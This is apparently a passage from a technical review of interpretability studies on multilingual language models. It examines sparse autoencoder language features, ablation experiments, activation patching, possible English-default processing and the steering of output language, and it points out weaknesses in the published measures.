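Overlap is judged high or low relative to the control ablations. Kazakh is a better comparison with Serbian than Russian is, because Russian is related to Serbian, so a high overlap could come from either the similarity of the languages or their shared script.

Researchers have to select the features to ablate separately for each script. Features selected on Latin text may hardly fire on Cyrillic text, and the lack of reactivation would then look like an effect of script. Researchers should also compare features by dictionary index rather than by content label, since these labels are less reliable in Serbian, particularly in Cyrillic.

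The dataset has 90 sentences for each form of Serbian, which is too few to establish that the features are dormant. A feature that fires in none of them could still fire in about 3% of sentences. Shuffling the words would be a useful further test. If the same features reactivate on shuffled text, they probably don't depend on syntax.

### Features that recur but do nothing

A feature that reactivates in every language may not have the same function in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tests this with features that become active when a prompt asks Gemma 2 2B to translate.

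The researchers searched for features in four settings: English to Chinese with an English prompt, Chinese to English with a Chinese prompt, and Chinese to Japanese with a prompt in either language. To qualify, a feature had to fire often and strongly, and removing it had to move the residual stream in a consistent direction. Twenty-two features qualified in all four settings. The researchers then doubled or removed each feature on new examples and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. A feature that helps the model translate should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed.

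Of the 22 features, only feature 5717 in layer 10 consistently raised the score when doubled (by 2.3 to 5.2 points) and lowered it when removed (by 0.5 to 5.9 points). Most of the others had small or inconsistent effects. Some had large effects that didn't fit the expected pattern. For example, removing feature 348 in layer 25 lowered the score by 8.7 to 12.1 points in three settings but raised it by 3.0 in the fourth, and doubling it lowered the score in all four.

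Doubling feature 5717 also improved translation outside the original settings, in all 23 combinations of languages and prompts that the team tried. The feature seems to affect whether the model starts translating. When asked to translate English into Chinese, the model failed to produce recognisable Chinese 35.6% of the time. This failure rate fell to 21.9% with the feature doubled and rose to 52.9% with it removed. The result was similar in Gemma 3 4B, where one of the 22 recurring features behaved as expected.

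The other 21 features may still matter in combination, since Nguyen and colleagues tested them only one at a time. But the result is a good reason to run a double ablation in each language for a feature like D1, which appears in every diagonal cell. If removing D1 after the language features raises the loss by 0.50 nats in French and 0.02 in Spanish but lowers it by 0.10 in Korean, D1 clearly helps only in French and makes the Korean predictions slightly worse.

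### Similar activations, different effects

Bogdanov and Huang tested the function of features more directly by swapping their values between languages. They found the features that were active in a model's solutions to the same problem in two languages. They replaced the values of those features in one solution with the values from the other and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. If a feature has the same role in both languages, the swap should change the prediction little. They aligned the solutions by counting back from the end of the reasoning, because the same step falls at different positions in different languages.

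The experiments used an ordinary TopK SAE and a *geometry-invariant* SAE (GI-SAE), which has an extra training objective that rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. As intended, the GI-SAE made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer, but it made the swaps less disruptive per shared feature in only some of the models.

| Model | Active features shared between languages, ordinary SAE | Layers where the GI-SAE made swaps less disruptive |
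|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest increase in similarity of any model, but swaps became less disruptive in fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, similarity rose while swaps became more disruptive in every layer tested.

The Qwen result of 25 out of 25 is also a little less clear than it looks, because the measure divides the disruption by the number of shared features. In layer 17 of the smaller model, disruption per shared feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, which counts as an improvement. But the number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47, so the total disruption rose from about 0.88 to 1.36. In most of that model's other layers, both total and per-feature disruption fell.

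A dictionary trained to align languages is a poor choice for measuring overlap between cells. Its training rewards overlap, so the cells could look more alike without any change in the language model.

The swap would work well on dormant features. After removing the language features from both versions of a sentence, the researcher could insert D1's Korean value into the French run, then repeat this with its Korean value from an unrelated sentence as a control. The double ablation should come first, because if D1 has no effect on the output, swapping its value will change nothing and D1 will look interchangeable between the two languages.

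### Three possible patterns

The simplest result would be that the same feature reactivates in every language. If it also reduces the damage in each language, the model may have a shared fallback for missing language information. The main alternative is that the feature responds to any damage, in which case the control ablations should activate it too.

If each language has its own reactivated feature, each may have its own backup, or the SAE may have split one shared feature into several, as SAEs often do. The researcher can check whether the features have similar decoder directions, and whether replacing one with another in the ablated run leaves the predictions about the same. If both are true, splitting is the better explanation. If the languages use different scripts, the backups might instead be specific to the scripts. The Serbian test would help to check this.

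Reactivation might also occur only when the researcher removes English features from English text. Multilingual models seem to rely heavily on English internally, so they may have more ways to compensate when English features are removed. This would fit the result in *LangFIR* that ablations harmed mainly the target language, except when the target was English. However, an SAE trained mostly on English also has more features that could show a response to an English ablation. If the pattern disappears with an SAE trained on balanced multilingual text and ablations of equal strength, it came from the measurement rather than the model.

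## What published ablations of language features show

Several teams have removed language features from a model and measured the effect on its predictions, its translations or the language it writes in. None of them reported whether a dormant feature became active afterwards. Their results do show how much a model depends on language features, and some suggest that something in the model compensates when a few are removed.

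### Removing a language's top features

The three most similar studies removed the features in different ways.

| Study | Model | Edit | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Projected out a language's top two features, one layer at a time | Prediction loss |
| *LangFIR* | Llama 3.1 8B | The same, with features from its own selection method | Prediction loss |
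| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Subtracted a fixed amount of many features, in several layers at once | Perplexity |

In all three studies, the ablations mainly harmed the language whose features they targeted. The damage varied a lot between layers in the tests by Deng and colleagues, and in *LangFIR* it was generally larger in later layers. *LangFIR* takes this as evidence that language-specific information is concentrated late in the model. But a late ablation also leaves fewer layers to compensate for the damage, and loss alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

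The edit that Andrylie and colleagues made isn't a true removal. At every token, they changed the output of the feed-forward block to

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha\, z_j^{\max} d_j$$

where $z_j^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature $j$ anywhere in the corpus and $\alpha$ is negative for suppression. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on how active the feature is at that token. One of their English features has activations of up to 16.7. With $\alpha = -1$, chosen here for illustration, a token where it fires at 2 would end up with −14.7 units of it, and a token where it is silent with −16.7. A feature that switched on after such an edit could be responding to a large negative amount of English, which no ordinary text produces.

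Adding the same features had little effect on perplexity in their own language but could affect it in other languages. It could also change the language of text the model generated without a prompt.

In unedited runs, Deng and colleagues also saw what looks like competition between languages. A Spanish opening made the Spanish feature more active on a French or Korean noun and made the noun's own language feature less active. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

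That is what we'd expect if the Spanish feature were suppressing the French one, but both features could instead be responding to the Spanish opening. An easy test would be to remove the Spanish feature and check whether the French one recovers. The French feature isn't dormant, but its recovery would show that one language feature can suppress another.

### Why two French features do more damage together

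Removing the top two French features of Gemma 2 2B together did more damage than the sum of removing each separately, but only on French text. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects in every layer. Deng and colleagues call the French features synergistic.

Redundancy is a natural explanation, but it doesn't require a dormant feature, because the feature that compensates when the other is ablated was already active. If a dormant feature took over once both were ablated, it would reduce the combined damage, so a large combined effect is slight evidence against a successful takeover.

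The loss function could also produce the pattern without any redundancy. In a constructed example, the model chooses between the right French word and one alternative. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the right word's lead in raw score. The lead starts at 3, and each French feature contributes 2 of it.

| Features removed | Lead $m$ | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.05 | – |
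| One | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Both | −1 | 1.31 | 1.26 |

Removing both features does more than twice the combined damage of removing each one alone (0.53), although the features are unrelated. The loss curve is steeper when the model is already doing badly, so the second removal does more damage than the first.

This could explain the other languages too. The changes on Japanese text were close to zero, and the loss curve is almost straight over such small changes. The changes on Spanish text were large in some layers, apparently because French and Spanish share a top feature there. If that feature causes nearly all the damage, the combined effect will still be close to the sum of the separate effects.

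Measuring the lead instead of the loss would remove this problem. If the combined effect on the lead were still larger than the sum of the separate effects, the features would be interacting inside the model. Testing whether a third feature had compensated for the ablation would still require recording the later features and performing a double ablation.

### The missing English effect

Removing the top two English features in *LangFIR* had almost no effect on the loss in most layers. The top English feature barely fires, so other parts of the model probably had little to compensate for.

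Projection makes the result a little more informative than subtraction would have, because it also removed whatever other features contributed along the two directions. The model evidently doesn't need much from those directions to predict English. The result doesn't show whether it could still do so without the rest of its English signal.

### Reading French without writing it

Loss on French text depends both on how well a model understands the preceding text and on how strongly it favours French words. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 ICML paper, separates the two. Ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but did not impair its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such edits change what the model tends to say without removing its knowledge.

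This is a striking result for a single feature, and it fits the idea that models understand French largely through features shared across languages. The language that replaces French in the model's output is relevant to dormancy, but the paper's abstract doesn't name it or report the activations of other features.

Even a complete switch to English could happen without a dormant feature turning on, if English was already the second most likely language. If the first word of an answer has a 55% chance of being French and a 45% chance of being English, lowering the French scores by 0.4 reverses those figures. A model that always picks the most likely word will then start in English, and will probably continue in English because the answer has begun that way.

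The same example shows why the contrast between writing and reading could be exaggerated. A shift of 0.4 took the model from always writing in French to never doing so. On a multiple-choice question about a French text, the same shift might cut the right answer's lead from 3.0 to 2.6, but the model would still answer correctly and its reading score would not change.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an attempt to compare the effects of ablation on comprehension and production fairly. The experiment ablated one attention head, attention block or feed-forward block at a time, and used graded scores for comprehension and production instead of counting right answers. It also controlled for how much each ablation changed the model's next-token predictions overall. Even so, the paper withdraws two of its statistics. One depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores, and the other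 was explained by a term that both scores contained. So comprehension may well survive the French ablation better than production does, but it is hard to say by how much.

### When Gemma chooses a language

If removing French features makes a model write English, an English signal must take effect somewhere in the model. Qian and Scherrer looked for the point where Gemma 3 4B's output language becomes fixed, using *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another.

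The researchers started with sentences that the model translates well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese when given the same content. Each prompt contained five sample translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers copied the residual stream at that final token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and only while the model chose its first output token.

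A successful patch could be transferring the sentence's content, the choice of language, or both. To separate these, they compared four kinds of donor:

- **Matched:** the state from the good run on the same sentence.
- **Shuffled:** the state from a good run on a different sentence.
- **Mean:** the average state over all the good runs, rescaled to a normal length.
- **Mean difference:** the average good state minus the average bad state, added to the bad run's own state.

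Only the matched donor contains the right content, so an effect that all four share must come from something else.

For six pairs in which the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language, patching had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the chrF++ score, which here measures overlap with the English reference translation, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The two averages did about as well. So by layer 16 the final token carries a signal for English that doesn't depend on the sentence.

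Content arrives one layer later, at layer 17. In pairs where both runs had the same target language, the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one was 0.43 points at layer 16 and 4.43 at layer 17. A reading test showed the same pattern on questions that the model had answered wrongly. Patching in the matched state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled state stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

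When the good run was going to produce a language other than English, the patch worked less often than for English, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. It changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, and from Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%.

The order was the same in two other models, although the change was more gradual in Llama.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
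|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| SAE fidelity | 90–96% | 45–73% | 26–55% |

Fidelity here is 100% minus the reconstruction error's length as a percentage of the activation's length. It is harsher than explained variance, which uses squared lengths. At 45% fidelity, the error has 55% of the activation's length but only 30% of its squared length.

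### Is English the default?

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as the model favouring English by default before it switches to the requested language. The patching results alone don't establish this, because the donor states came from runs whose prompts asked for English. Those states would carry a signal for English whether or not it is the model's default.

The mean-difference donor is the difference between the average states of the good and bad runs, so it cancels anything they have in common, including any English signal equally strong in every run at layer 16. Adding this difference worked about as well as using the full states, so the runs heading for English must have carried something that the other runs lacked or had less of. That looks more like an early response to the request for English than a default present in every run.

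English does have a special status, since the model acts on a request for English about eight layers before it acts on one for Russian. Other well-resourced languages in Latin script may share that status, because the paper groups English with them.

The best evidence for an English default comes from runs without patching. The team applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states, a method called the *logit lens*, to see which words each layer favoured. During translation from English into Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian), the probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The model seems to lean towards English before producing Norwegian.

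However, English was the source language in the test sentence and all five samples of each prompt. The probabilities that the paper quotes for Russian and Chinese also come from translation out of English. The preference for English in the intermediate layers could therefore be left over from the source text. Deng and colleagues also warn that the logit lens often makes large errors outside the last few layers.

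A fairer test would apply the logit lens to translation from Chinese into Nynorsk or from Khmer into German, both of which the study includes. If English words still peaked in the middle layers, the case that English is a default would be much stronger. Researchers could then subtract the English direction at layer 16 from the same runs. If English is a default that later layers must override, subtracting it should make the requested language emerge earlier or more often.

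### A signal that SAE features miss

The English signal, whether or not it is a default, matters for dormant features because SAEs represent it badly. Qian and Scherrer measured how much of the mean-difference donor's direction they could rebuild from the decoder directions of the 50 top-ranked SAE features. They recovered 80% of its squared length at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. The fit was worst where the signal took effect. Doubling the number of features raised the figure at layer 15 only to 54%.

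They then tried to change the output language with SAE features. At the final token, they removed features linked to the bad run's translation direction, added features linked to the good run's, or did both. They used three to seven features per layer, after checking by hand that each was related to the right language. The full states and the averages had put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but the SAE edits left the share of English outputs at its normal 0% to 5%, even with a smaller dictionary, up to 100 features, or four times the strength.

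SAE features can still change a model's language in some cases. Chou and colleagues changed a single feature at one layer in two Gemma models and got the language they wanted up to 90% of the time. But their targets were Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. Languages other than English may be easier to switch on with one feature, which would fit the trouble *LangFIR* had finding strong English features. The models and dictionaries also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

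The SAE edits also failed for Qwen, but its SAEs reconstruct the final token poorly. For Llama, the reconstruction was too poor to run the test. Qian and Scherrer also point out that a different dictionary might represent the signal better, and that other token positions might carry it.

The result still shows how any search for dormant features could miss a language switch. If removing the French features releases an English signal like this one, the residual stream would move along a direction that many features each capture slightly. Every pre-activation might rise a little without crossing its threshold, so the search would find no dormant feature even as the model switched to English. To catch such cases, researchers should also measure how far the ablation moves the stream along the average difference between English and French runs.

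For closely related languages, the top 50 features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Swedish from Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian. But neither the SAE edits nor the full matched state changed the output language much at those layers. The matched state changed it in 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% normally. A Swedish feature that reactivated at the final token could therefore accurately indicate Swedish without affecting what the model writes.

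Another of the team's experiments comes closer to releasing a language signal by removing features. Before patching, they subtracted the active features tied to particular sentences from each donor state and kept those that were active in at least 90% of runs for that pair. At layer 16, this raised the share of English outputs from 39% to 84% in one pair and from 57% to 86% in another, but barely changed it in the other four.

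As a control, they removed an equal amount of randomly chosen active features. In the first of those two pairs, the share still rose, to 56%, so part of the gain didn't depend on which features they removed. In the second, it fell to 10%. Features tied to the sentence can apparently interfere with the English signal. But that signal was already present in the donor, so no dormant feature had to become active.

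### Does English hold other languages down?

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that English-dominated models have learned other languages but systematically suppress them. They argue that editing a small set of features, a method they call Neural FOXP2, can make Hindi or Spanish the default language in Llama 3 8B.

Their main measure uses prompts that don't say which language to answer in. At each of the first three output tokens, they add up the probability of all target-language tokens and subtract the probability of all English ones:

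$$\Delta M = M_{\mathrm{target}} - M_{\mathrm{English}}$$

The team trained an autoencoder for each layer and chose features that were more active on the target language than on English and that raised $\Delta M$ when strengthened. They then pushed those features along the main directions in which the features change between English and the target language, and subtracted what they call an English attractor.

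| Edit | $\Delta M$ for Hindi | $\Delta M$ for Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Random features | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Instruction to answer in the language | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Selected features, without the main directions | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Full method | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This is fairly good evidence of steering. The full method did better than simply asking for the language, and the random features had little effect. Scores on other tasks hardly changed.

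An increase in $\Delta M$ is much weaker evidence of suppression. A negative $\Delta M$ shows that the model prefers English when nobody specifies a language, which could be because English suppresses Hindi or because nothing in the prompt calls for Hindi. Raising $\Delta M$ doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Hindi tokens have a total probability of 0.20, English tokens 0.75 and everything else 0.05, so $\Delta M$ is −0.55. Adding about 2 to the raw score of every Hindi token would raise $\Delta M$ to 0.30, the same as the full method, without changing the raw scores of English tokens.

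To test suppression, the team would have to subtract English without pushing towards Hindi. Their main results don't include such an edit, and the range of settings they describe excludes it, because the strength of the subtraction is a multiple of the strength of the push. Setting the push to zero also sets the subtraction to zero.

The subtraction doesn't seem to remove English features. In the paper's formula, the English attractor is the average activation of the features selected for the target language, measured on prompts with no specified language. Subtracting it for Hindi therefore lowers the activation of features that the team chose because they respond more to Hindi than to English, and leaves all other features unchanged.

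Even if an edit removed only English, researchers would need a better measure than $\Delta M$, because probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, cutting the English tokens' weight to a quarter would raise $\Delta M$ from −0.55 to 0.03 without changing the Hindi scores. This would look like a release of Hindi, but the increase would come entirely from the drop in English. To demonstrate a release, researchers would need to show that the raw scores of Hindi tokens, or the pre-activations of Hindi features, rose by more than they do under control ablations.

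Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their edit can switch other features on or off by pushing them across the activation threshold. They list comparing the most active features before and after the edit as a possible check. That comparison might miss a feature that switches on only weakly, but it comes closer to testing for dormant features than measuring loss or output language does.
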